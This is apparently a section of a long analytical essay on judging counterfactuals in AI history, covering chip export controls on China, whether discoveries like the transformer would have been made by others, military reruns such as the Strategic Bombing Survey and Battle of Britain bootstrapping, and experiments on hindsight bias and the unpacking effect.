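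Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips, which suggests how much more they might have bought. If most were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, delivering all of them would have more than doubled China's compute. But a company that expects officials to refuse part of its order may ask for more than it wants. Years of shortage had also built up demand that would not have existed without the controls.

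Some of the extra purchases would have replaced chips that Chinese companies used anyway. Companies that could buy chips freely would have had little reason to smuggle them and less reason to rent them abroad or buy slower Chinese ones. If, for illustration, Chinese companies had owned a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and rented none, they would have had 4 million. That is about four times what Epoch AI's estimate implies they owned, but only 1.4 times ChinaTalk's total.

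Without the controls, American companies might have had less compute. Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that when demand exceeds what factories can make, selling chips to China leaves fewer for everyone else. The controls may therefore have widened the gap between American and Chinese laboratories both by limiting China's supply and by leaving American laboratories chips that Chinese ones would have bought.

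It is even less clear which models China would have had. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models' quality, but might have made it harder to offer them to many users. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access after releasing its reasoning model R1 that year, presumably because it had too few chips. But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories might therefore have had many more customers but only slightly better models.

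Chinese models might not keep pace with American ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reported that Chinese models had stayed a fairly steady distance behind, and tentatively attributed this to a compute gap that had not changed much either. But American companies were building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies could not match. Chinese chipmakers cannot easily make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

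### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Some critics think the controls have helped China. Brookings published an argument that scarcity would increase AI investment within China. Kumar (2025), an engineering professor, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, so China can succeed without them. This is true of any one model, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can train less when computing costs more.

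Their best-known example is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on slightly better chips and scored about the same or worse on tests. DeepSeek's founder said before the release that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", so the company clearly felt the shortage. But DeepSeek-V3 used a mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had developed for large language models years earlier without a shortage of chips. DeepSeek also trained the model on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. The example therefore shows what a skilled team could do under loose controls, and a stricter ban might have had a different effect.

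In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied public language-model projects to modify them, before and after major American policy announcements. After the announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models and running them more cheaply after the 2022 controls.

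The timing is suggestive, but the controls may not be the only cause. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models would have risen sharply even without them. China's government had also promoted open-source software before the controls tightened. The researchers claim only an association.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), by contrast, argues that Huawei would be a much greater threat to Nvidia in an "alternative universe" without the controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He noted that in 2020, before the United States restricted Nvidia's chips, China had told its industry to stop using foreign technology within three years. If so, the controls did not start China's drive to make its own chips, though they may have made it more urgent.

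CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against using anecdotes to decide what would have happened without controls. It discusses Chinese solar and electric car companies, which became formidable competitors without export controls prompting them to compete. If controls had been in place, an observer might easily have credited them for the same success.

A shortage of compute can make researchers more efficient and still slow them down. If compute grows at its usual rate of 4.1-fold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute is about 1.6 years behind. If it needs only a third as much compute for the same result, the delay shrinks to about ten months, provided its rivals don't adopt the same improvements. Epoch AI stresses this condition because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American laboratories read the papers.

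Epoch AI thinks the most useful shortcut for laboratories with less compute is to train on the output of better models, a practice loosely called distillation. It guesses that this could cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Chinese progress under the chip controls therefore depends partly on American progress. If American laboratories had also been short of chips, Chinese laboratories would have had weaker models to learn from, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about the effects of a worldwide compute cap.

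### The missing comparison group

To measure the effect of the chip controls, a researcher would want a second China with the same engineers, companies and government but free access to chips, and no country is close to that. The United States is the usual comparison, but its companies may have gained chips because of the controls, and they also learn from Chinese research. European companies could buy Nvidia's chips throughout, but Europe has a different industry and less state support for it.

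Comparing Chinese companies with one another doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls. The controls affected large companies such as ByteDance less than smaller ones, because the large companies could rent big data centres in Southeast Asia. But ByteDance also had more money and engineers, so it would probably have trained better models than smaller companies even without the controls.

Comparing China before and after October 2022 is also hard, because the limits on its chip supply kept changing. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for a year afterwards, and smuggling grew from 2024. By late 2026 the Chinese government was holding back H200s that the United States had approved. A laboratory that ran short of chips that autumn might have been limited by American controls, Chinese restrictions or both.

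The controls may also have changed what outsiders can observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they gave Chinese supercomputer owners a reason to be more secretive, especially about smuggled chips. Its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance. That share has been fairly stable, so the database may still show trends, but the missing machines could differ from the ones it includes.

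### Would someone else have found it?

In a history with less compute, researchers could not have run some of the experiments they did. In a history without a particular laboratory or inventor, the question is whether someone else would have made the same discovery, which is also central to the dispute over whether AI's founders mattered.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone, that two or more people made independently. In 1961, Robert Merton reported on a study of 264 such cases and argued that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have been made by only one person because other researchers gave up when they saw that somebody had beaten them.

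The lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't directly show how often a discovery would have been made without its discoverer. A simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose the number of people who independently make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of rare events, with average $m$. Discoveries with three discoverers should then be $m/3$ times as common as those with two. Merton's cases included 179 with two and 51 with three, so $m$ is about 0.85. If one discoverer had never lived, the chance that at least one other person would have made the discovery is $1 - e^{-m}$, or about 57 per cent.

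That figure could easily be wrong in either direction. It is too low if many people abandon their work when a rival publishes, as Merton thought. It is too high if the lists count discoveries as the same when they were only similar. It also doesn't account for important problems attracting more people. And it allows the second discovery to come decades later, a delay that would matter a great deal to someone forecasting AI.

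The transformer is hard to classify. Researchers developed several forms of its main component, attention, at nearly the same time. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, and teams at DeepMind and Facebook built networks that searched a memory in a similar way. If Bahdanau's team had not added attention to translation, someone else very likely would have within a year or two.

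The transformer went further by dropping the recurrent network. Researchers at Google had already done something similar in 2016, for the simpler task of comparing two sentences. But one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, went on to help invent the transformer, so this was more an earlier stage of the same work than an independent discovery. The closest rival was ConvS2S, a translation system that Facebook researchers published in May 2017, a month before the transformer. It also used attention and could process a whole sentence at once in training, but it related nearby words by convolution, a method from image recognition.

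At least two large companies were trying to replace recurrent networks with something that suited modern chips, which makes a long delay in inventing the transformer less likely. Barnett's figures support the same conclusion, since hundreds of groups could have afforded the eight chips used to train it. But nobody is known to have built the same architecture independently, and nobody had a reason to after it was published in June 2017. Without the transformer, researchers might have spent years improving ConvS2S, and it isn't known how well that design would have scaled.

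Discoveries that need large training runs have fewer possible inventors. Epoch AI notes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more compute than most other developers, perhaps because such discoveries need a lot of it. But these companies also pay the highest salaries, so talent may explain some of the pattern. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

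### Copying what already works

Rivals often match a new AI system within months, but by then they know that the idea works, and often something about how. Their speed therefore doesn't show that they would soon have invented it themselves.

DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far more accurately than earlier programs. About seven months later, a small academic team had a program, RoseTTAFold, that came fairly close. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

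The academics had not seen DeepMind's code or its full paper, which appeared on the same day as theirs. But they knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and a single trained system to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, so they could ignore many other approaches. Their success shows that a capable team could fill in the details within months, but not how long the team would have taken to choose this approach without DeepMind's example.

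Reasoning models followed a similar course. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

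If the rumour is true, Anthropic may already have had most of the pieces, and would then probably have built a reasoning model without OpenAI. Or the method may be so simple that a good team could copy it in two weeks from a few hints. The dates fit both explanations, which imply very different histories without o1. The dates are also a poor measure of how long rivals took, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

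A laboratory that immediately understands a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. It also has to decide that the method is worth the money, and a rival's success makes that decision much easier. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Landy had been trying for well over a year and had already come within about two seconds several times. Those earlier times, more than the 46-day gap, suggest that he might soon have succeeded without Bannister.

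The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be experiments, budgets or internal messages from before a rival's announcement. For example, if Google had been testing its own reasoning models in the summer of 2024, its later release would be good evidence that such models would have arrived without OpenAI. If Google began only after seeing o1, the time it took shows how quickly it could copy the idea. Without o1, Google might have had the idea a few months later, or spent years on something else.

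## Military reruns, war games and official surveys

Historians of AI rarely see the budgets and internal messages that would show what Google was planning before a rival's announcement. Military historians often have much better evidence, because armed forces count their losses every day and the winners of a war can question the losing side's leaders. American investigators did this in Japan in late 1945 and used what they learned to judge when the war would have ended without the atomic bombs.

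### Japan without the atomic bombs

The US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944 to assess what bombing had achieved. Its summary report on the Pacific war, published in July 1946, concluded that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered before 31 December 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. The earlier date mattered because American troops were due to land on the island of Kyushu that day.

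The Survey's connecting principle was that control of the air over Japan would have exerted enough pressure by itself to make Japan surrender. Japan had about a tenth of America's industrial potential and had lost much of its shipping, and by July 1945 the bombing had reached only a fraction of its planned weight. Some Japanese leaders had given up hope of winning long before. Rear Admiral Takagi, a naval staff officer, concluded by early 1944 that Japan should seek a compromise peace. In May 1945 the six-member Supreme War Direction Council began discussing how to end the war, and on 20 June the Emperor told its members to plan to end it at once.

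But the council was split. The prime minister, foreign minister and navy minister would accept unconditional surrender, while the army minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted to fight on unless they got certain conditions. According to the Survey, this disagreement persisted "exactly as before" after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who chose surrender.

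In the Survey's account, the bombs helped break the deadlock. Without them, something else would have had to break it before November. Heavier conventional bombing might have been enough, since the Emperor already wanted peace, but that is a guess about what six men and the Emperor would have decided, and evidence about the state of Japan's factories can't settle it. The report says there is "little point" in attributing the surrender precisely to any one cause, shortly before it estimates when Japan would have surrendered without three of the possible causes.

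The historian Barton Bernstein argued in a 1995 article that the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders did not justify such a confident conclusion. For example, Prince Konoye, whom the Emperor had wanted to send to Moscow to negotiate, told the investigators that the war would probably have lasted all year. The military historian Gian Gentile also thought the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Before Hiroshima was bombed, Paul Nitze, who led much of the work in Japan, had already expected an early surrender, and Gentile argued that the report reflected this belief more than the interviews.

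Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, makes a more general objection while criticising Edward Fuller's use of economic data to argue that the bombs were unnecessary. Such data can show that a country is losing, but its leaders still have to decide to surrender, and they may delay to keep power or avoid punishment. A separate volume of the Survey had made the same point, calling the recognition of defeat "a political act".

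The economic data are also uncertain. Bernstein reports a Survey estimate that Japan had about 1.156 million barrels of aviation fuel on 1 July 1945, enough to last until late December at the recent rate of about 200,000 barrels a month. But investigators could find only 316,000 barrels, which would have run out in mid-August. Even an exact figure would not show when Japan's leaders would have learned of the shortage, or whether it would have changed their minds.

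Bernstein thinks Japan might well have surrendered before November if the United States had softened its terms and waited for the Soviet attack while continuing the blockade and bombing. The Survey's counterfactual includes neither softer terms nor a Soviet attack. Bernstein also points out that the date of surrender matters. By one estimate he cites, the war was killing about 100,000 people a week, so ending it on 31 October instead of 15 August would have meant roughly a million more deaths. "Japan would have surrendered anyway" is therefore a poor summary of the Survey's conclusion, which allows for a war several months longer.

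The armed services had an interest in the answer. The army's air forces wanted to become an independent service, and it helped their case if bombing could have defeated Japan without an invasion. The navy wanted credit for its carriers and submarines. Fuller quotes senior officers who called the atomic bombs unnecessary, but Bernstein thinks probably all of them except Eisenhower were also promoting their own services. He finds no good evidence that any of them opposed using the bomb before Hiroshima. Admiral Nimitz, who condemned its use after the war, had been eager to use more bombs after Nagasaki.

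The Survey could be right even though it had a stake in the answer. It also contradicted President Truman, who had said that Japan would not have surrendered without the bomb, so it was not simply telling the government what it wanted to hear. But its conclusion is hard to check, because the Survey combined thousands of facts into one judgement without showing how much weight it gave each. A historian who asked AI executives how the field would have developed without their companies would have the same difficulty, and the executives would have similar reasons to exaggerate.

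### The invasion of England, played in 1974

A war game makes people work through the intermediate steps. In 1974 officers at the Staff College, Sandhurst, played out Operation Sea Lion, Germany's plan to invade southern England in September 1940. According to War History Online's *Operation Sealion*, the organisers based the scenario on both sides' known plans and on Admiralty weather records for that month. British and German officers commanded their own countries' forces from separate rooms, and the moves appeared on a scale model of south-east England. The umpires included Adolf Galland, a German fighter pilot in the Battle of Britain, and the German admiral Friedrich Ruge.

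In a 1974 war game of a German invasion of England, about 90,000 German troops got ashore on 22 September. Powell, in *When Hitler Invaded England … in 1974*, reports that the Royal Navy caught a second landing at dawn on 25 September and sank 65 per cent of the landing craft. Only about 15,400 of the 90,000 soldiers returned to France, and all six umpires declared a British victory.

These details come from popular retellings. *Operation Sea Lion (1974 Sandhurst Wargame)*, a post on an alternate-history forum, warns that the circulating summary does not fully match the report in the *Daily Telegraph Magazine* of May 1974 or the notes of the game's designer, Paddy Griffith.

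Accounts differ on the game's assumptions. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, says the organisers moved the Royal Air Force (RAF) back to Oxford, kept the Royal Navy from opposing the first landing and allowed the Germans complete surprise. It says that without these rules the invaders never reached the shore. If so, the defeat proves more, because Germany lost despite several large advantages. But other accounts disagree about the surprise, and readers can't tell how much the defeat proves without knowing how generous the rules were.

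One game is weak evidence about Germany's chance of success. If that chance had been 50 per cent, Britain would still have won a single game half the time. Ten independent games without a German success would be much stronger evidence, because if Germany's chance had been 26 per cent, it would fail ten times in a row only about one time in twenty. The six umpires' unanimity cannot replace further games, because they all watched the same one.

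The players also knew that the real Germany had called off the invasion and lost the war, which may have made the German side cautious or the umpires harder to convince. The way the invasion failed is still informative. The landed army needed supplies and reinforcements, so the German navy had to keep crossing the Channel in slow barges against a much stronger fleet. The number of soldiers lost would vary from game to game, but this supply problem would come up in nearly all of them.

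### Ten thousand Battles of Britain

In 1940, Germany wanted control of the air before invading Britain, but failed to get it. Many historians blame its decision in early September to switch its main target from airfields to London. In *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (2020), Fagan, Horwood and colleagues tested this view and several others by rearranging the daily records of the battle.

The method, bootstrapping, treats each day as a draw from a larger collection of days that could have happened. The computer builds an alternative campaign by picking real days at random and putting each one back after use, so some days appear several times and others not at all. It does this 10,000 times and counts how often each side wins. The method relies only on the losses the two sides actually suffered, not on a theory of air combat.

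The researchers change the German strategy by making some days more likely to come up. Of the 112 days they classified by target, the Germans mainly attacked airfields on 16 (14 per cent) and London and its surroundings on 36. In one alternative, the Germans never bomb London and spend 43 of 89 days (48 per cent) on airfields.

The RAF was shorter of pilots than of aircraft, so the researchers measured its strength by the number of pilots. On day $t$ the strength of Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, was

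$$B(t) = B_0 + 0.85 \times 11t - L(t),$$

where $B_0$ is the number of pilots at the start (1,259 on 6 July), 11 is the average number of new pilots a day and $L(t)$ is the number lost so far. A new pilot counts as 0.85 of an experienced one because new pilots were more likely to be lost within a month. Germany wins a simulated campaign, and launches its invasion, if this strength stays below a threshold from 15 days to 5 days before a date with suitable tides.

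Nobody knows the right threshold, so Fagan and colleagues worked backwards from what historians believe. For someone who thinks Britain had a 50 per cent chance of winning the real battle, the threshold is 1,437.5 pilots, because the unaltered simulation then gives Britain the same chance. A belief that Britain had an 84 per cent chance implies a threshold of 1,383, and a belief that it had a 97.7 per cent chance implies 1,328.5. The researchers then changed the campaign while keeping these three thresholds.

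| Change to the German campaign | Britain's chance if it was really 50% | If it was really 84% | If it was really 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to London in September | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| London never a target, more attacks on airfields | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Three weeks earlier, no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
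| Three weeks earlier, London never a target | almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

The historians would still disagree about Britain's chances in each case, but all of them should lower their estimates. Even someone who thinks Britain was almost certain to win the real battle should accept, if the method is sound, that Germany would probably have won by concentrating on airfields from the start. (A press release from the University of York attributed the fall from 98 to 34 per cent to an earlier start and airfield attacks together. In the paper, the change of targets alone has that effect.)

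The method is sound only if the extra days would have resembled the recorded ones. In the first row of the table, the 14 days from 24 August to 6 September stand in for 44, so each appears about three times on average. Fagan and colleagues admit they can't know how the British would have responded to a longer attack on their airfields. For example, Fighter Command could have moved its squadrons north of the Thames, out of reach of many raids. The Germans might also have run short of bombers, or become better at finding the airfields that mattered.

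The definition of victory is also odd, because all three thresholds are higher than the number of pilots Fighter Command had on 6 July, so it can "lose" with more pilots than it started with. The researchers reply that the threshold is only a way to translate one belief into another, and that the changes in probability are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. This defence works best when the campaign dates stay the same. Fighter Command was growing, so an earlier campaign makes its strength more likely to fall below a fixed threshold, even if the Germans fight no better.

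An earlier start is also the least believable of the changes. The German air force was fighting in France until late June and lost 1,428 aircraft there, about half its operational strength. To start three weeks sooner, it would have needed an easier victory in France or a much faster recovery. The researchers recognise this cotenability problem and conclude that, without serious changes to the past, Germany had little prospect of launching an invasion that relied on control of the air.

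They also reran the battle with more typical weather, to show how such a change can mislead. Britain's chance rose from 50 to 58 per cent, but probably not because of the weather itself. Clear days were more common in some phases of the battle than in others, so changing the weather also changed the mix of German tactics, a mistake that was not visible in the output.

Germany would have needed to win in the air and then invade successfully. Fagan and colleagues leave out the invasion, which the Sandhurst officers war-gamed. If Germany had a 60 per cent chance of controlling the air and then a 10 per cent chance of a successful invasion, its overall chance would have been 6 per cent. A large change in its chance of winning the air battle may therefore make little difference to its chance of taking London.

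### How lucky were the British at Dogger Bank?

*Weighing the Fog of War* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) reran a naval battle without changing anyone's decisions. On 24 January 1915, five British battlecruisers (large, fast and thinly armoured warships) chased three German ones and an older cruiser, the Blücher, near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. A confused British signal let the German battlecruisers escape while the British ships concentrated on the Blücher and sank it. Many people in Britain believed that they would have won a great victory if the signal had been clear.

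On paper the British had the advantage. Naval officers of the time used a model, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side does damage in proportion to its numbers. If the ships on both sides are equally good, a fleet of $R$ ships that destroys a fleet of $B$ ships has $\sqrt{R^2 - B^2}$ left. Five ships would therefore destroy four and have three left.

MacKay and colleagues used a version that includes chance. Each gun turret fires one shell at a time, and each shell has some probability of hitting, some probability of disabling a turret and a small probability of destroying the ship. They estimated these probabilities from Dogger Bank and from the larger Battle of Jutland in 1916, where many of the same ships fought. They simulated Dogger Bank millions of times with varied estimates and kept the runs that came closest to the actual numbers of hits, turrets lost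 and ships lost on each side.

The simulations matched the number of hits well, but not the damage. By the time the first ships dropped out of the real battle, the Germans had hit the British 22 times without sinking a ship. In the median simulation, the British lost one. The researchers conclude that the British were very lucky and that the confused signal almost certainly saved them from losses by cutting the battle short. They don't calculate a probability of victory. The simulation also stops before the signal, so their claim that a longer battle would have led to British losses is an extrapolation.

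When a model gives a real event a very low probability, either the event was a fluke or the model is wrong. MacKay and colleagues favour the first explanation because three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland after fires reached their ammunition, and they find no clear evidence that crews had handled ammunition more safely at Dogger Bank. But three explosions are a small sample for estimating the explosion rate at Dogger Bank, which was fought 16 months earlier. MacKay and colleagues also treat all German shells as slightly more effective than a British 12-inch shell, although the Blücher fired much lighter ones. The estimated explosion rate and the shell ratings could both make the British look luckier than they were.

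In a shorter account of the work, MacKay and colleagues write that the method suits only "very special, uncommon circumstances". The situation has to be simple, the model well founded and the estimates precise. Dogger Bank qualified because the fleets steamed in lines for hours and exchanged fire at long range.

### Why AI is harder to rerun

Days of air combat and shells fired at sea are recorded, repeated events, whereas OpenAI's founding and the invention of the transformer each happened once. Even a complete set of AI laboratory foundings would be poor material for a bootstrap, because each founding changed the conditions for the next, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic's. Similarly, Fagan and colleagues exclude the Waterloo campaign from their method because each day of the campaign radically affected the next.

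Resampling the years from 2012 to 2026 in any order could produce a history in which OpenAI launches ChatGPT before anyone invents the transformer. Keeping the years in order, as Fagan's team did with the phases of the battle, would prevent this but leave only one or two examples of each stage.

AI development does have some repeated events, such as training runs, test results and chip sales. For instance, a researcher could resample the 230 published models that Ho and colleagues collected to see how much their estimate of the transformer's advantage depends on a few unusual models. That would help answer a question about architecture, but it can't show whether Google would have released a chatbot without OpenAI.

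A simulation like the one for Dogger Bank would need a causal model of AI progress that experts trusted as much as naval officers trusted Lanchester's. These experts currently disagree even about how much algorithms depend on compute, so if a simulation implied that the chatbot boom was a fluke, the model would probably be wrong.

A game would be easier to arrange. People who know the companies could play Google, Microsoft and the US government in a world without OpenAI. Playing it out might raise questions that a written history skips, such as who would have hired OpenAI's researchers. Like the Sandhurst game, it would produce one possible course of events but no estimate of how likely it was.

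### Guidance for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts face the same shortage of repeated events and rely on structured reasoning instead. In a guide for the U.S. Army War College, Hendrickson asks them to provide a back-story, an account of the intervening events, and a conclusion matched to the decision it will support. That decision may be made under risk, where the probabilities are known well enough to use, or under uncertainty, where they are not.

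Hendrickson wants this procedure to unite or replace several methods analysts already use, including war games, scenarios and "What If?" analysis. His boldest proposal is that analysts always ask what would happen if an event occurred, instead of trying to determine whether it is probable.

That may suit an official preparing for a crisis, but a forecaster needs both answers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments cap compute, and that AI progress has an 80 per cent chance of halving if they do and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance that progress halves is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$, or 17 per cent, far below the 80 per cent chance under a cap.

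"What If?" analysis, a technique in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, works in the opposite direction from most counterfactual histories. The analyst assumes that a surprising event has already happened, reasons backwards to explain how it could have come about, and lists signs that it was on the way. For example, an analyst might assume that a Chinese laboratory has the world's best AI model in 2029, then work out the chips, staff and money it would have needed each year before that. One sign would be Chinese chip production rising much faster than expected in 2027.

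The Sherman Kent Center, a CIA centre for the study of analysis, says such techniques are meant to challenge assumptions and widen the range of outcomes that analysts consider. An analyst can do both and still assign bad probabilities. Experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, for example, suggest that imagining more alternatives can make people's probabilities less consistent.

There is little evidence that either Hendrickson's procedure or "What If?" analysis makes forecasts more accurate. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, found that the intelligence agencies strongly encouraged structured techniques but had made little effort to assess whether they improved analysis. RAND also did its own small review of intelligence reports and found that those using the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, but it did not compare the forecasts with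 what later happened. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later attempted that kind of test in simulated worlds.

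## Experiments on how experts judge what might have been

Intelligence analysts, war-game umpires and historians of AI have to judge how likely an alternative outcome was. Psychologists have tested such judgements since the 1970s and found two opposite errors. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along, while people who imagine the alternatives in detail tend to overestimate how likely they were.

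### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending and gave each of four other groups a different ending as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

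Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. Readers put the chance of a Gurkha victory at about 21 per cent when they did not know the outcome and about 38 per cent when they believed the Gurkhas had won. All the groups had read much the same facts, so most of the difference must come from believing they knew the result. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more likely than it seemed beforehand.

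Fischhoff also asked readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still gave it too high a probability, which suggests that they could not tell how much knowing it had affected them. He and Ruth Beyth found the same bias in memories of real forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

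Anyone who now says that large language models were bound to succeed may be showing the same hindsight bias. An executive who remembers knowing in 2019 that scaling would work may have given it an even chance then, which is another reason to prefer budgets and emails from the time over later recollections. Hindsight bias also favours the view that no single laboratory was essential, since someone who thinks ChatGPT was inevitable will readily believe that another company would have built it.

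One way to reduce hindsight bias is to imagine the opposite result. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that the bias was weaker, though still present, when people had to consider how an experiment could have turned out differently. This is a good reason to write counterfactual histories even if nobody can check them, although imagining alternatives can also be taken too far.

### Defending a general law

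In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied both errors among professional observers of world politics. A covering law is a general rule that explains many particular events, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence keeps nuclear powers from fighting one another. A close call casts doubt on such a law. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war, deterrence was less reliable than the law implies.

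In the survey studies, experts committed to a law tended to reject the scenarios that threatened it. The tendency was stronger among those with a high need for closure, who preferred definite answers and disliked ambiguity. Experts could defend the law by denying that the past event could easily have gone differently, by denying that the claimed result would have followed, or by accepting both and adding a second-order counterfactual in which later events undo the change.

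Someone who believes that compute drives AI progress can raise three objections to the claim that AI would have fallen ten years behind if Google had kept the transformer secret. They can say that Google's researchers would never have agreed to secrecy, that LSTMs would have done nearly as well with enough chips, or that another laboratory would soon have found a similar design.

Any of these replies might be correct, and if compute does drive progress, experts are right to reject the scenario. So a survey can't show that believers are wrong just by finding that they reject it. A double standard would count against them. For example, someone who says that another laboratory would soon have invented the transformer should be equally ready to say that a rival chip-maker would have replaced Nvidia.

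### One violent ending or six

The opposite error is the unpacking effect, in which the total probability people give an outcome rises when they judge its parts separately. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Their average answers added up to 73 per cent, although the three categories together cover the same deaths.

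Tetlock and Lebow tested whether experts make the same mistake about history. They asked 64 experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end peacefully, as it did, and how likely it had been to end more violently. Some experts judged the violent endings as a whole, while others judged six kinds separately. The kinds differed in location (within the Caribbean or beyond it) and severity (fewer than 100 casualties, more casualties from conventional weapons, or nuclear war).

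The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Experts with a low need for closure, who were the most willing to consider alternatives, gave probabilities that added up to 1.12 when the violent endings were a single category and 1.38 when they were split into six.

Splitting the endings also weakened the influence of theory. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the experts' theoretical commitments and their judgements fell from 0.61 to 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation in judgements that theory could account for fell from about 37 to 7 per cent. But the sample was small, and if the two groups were equal in size, a difference this large between the correlations would arise by chance about one time in ten.

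Tetlock and Lebow concluded that openness to more possibilities can make experts' probabilities less consistent, because they can lose track of how much probability they have already assigned. Experts who rely on a theory can avoid this problem but may dismiss real possibilities.

This can happen without much imagination. An expert who is reluctant to call anything less than 5 per cent likely will give six endings a total of at least 30 per cent, even if the right figure for the whole category is 10. Or the list may remind the expert of real dangers, such as a clash at sea, that did not come to mind when the question was simply about violence. In that case the higher figure for violence may be more accurate, and the mistake is in not lowering the figure for peace.

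A total of 1.38 doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A total of 1 wouldn't show that the probabilities are right, either. Someone who says that peace was certain and violence impossible is consistent, but few historians of the crisis would agree.

### Splitting a world without OpenAI

Suppose a forecaster thinks that without OpenAI there is a 60 per cent chance that capable chatbots would have reached the public at least a year later than they did, and a 40 per cent chance that they would not. Someone then asks for the probability of each way in which the delay could have come about. To keep the routes from overlapping, each one covers only the worlds in which it is the main cause of the delay. The forecaster might give these answers:

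| Main cause of the delay | Probability |
|---|---|
| Google keeps its chatbots private to protect its search engine | 20% |
| No laboratory pays for a model the size of GPT-3 until years later | 20% |
| Investors hold back because no product has impressed them | 20% |
| OpenAI's researchers scatter and no team has enough of them | 15% |
| Something else | 10% |
| **Total** | **85%** |

None of these probabilities looks unreasonable by itself, but if the forecaster still gives a 40 per cent chance to no delay, the total is 125 per cent.

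Dividing everything by 1.25 makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent and leaves a 68 per cent chance of a delay. This only hides the problem, because the answer now depends on which side the forecaster split. The forecaster could instead have given the delay a single estimate of 60 per cent and listed separate ways to avoid it, such as Google releasing a chatbot in 2023 or some of its researchers leaving to start a company. Those might have added up to 70 per cent, and scaling the total of 130 per cent down to 100 would leave only a 46 per cent chance of a delay. With the same knowledge, the forecaster could therefore conclude either that a world without OpenAI would probably have seen a delay or that it probably would not.

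It helps to divide both sides in equal detail and check the total probability before going further, though the two sides rarely divide into equally natural parts. If the total is too high, the forecaster has to decide which probability was wrong.

Written alternate histories, like the one without Yudkowsky's influence, have a related problem, because the details that make them more convincing also make them less likely.

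### Eighty forecasts about China

In a 2021 pilot study of US-China relations, Scoblic and colleagues asked how much views of the future would have changed if past American policies had been different. To try to make experts' beliefs more consistent, they put the beliefs into a Bayesian net, a set of linked probabilities in which changing one changes those that depend on it.

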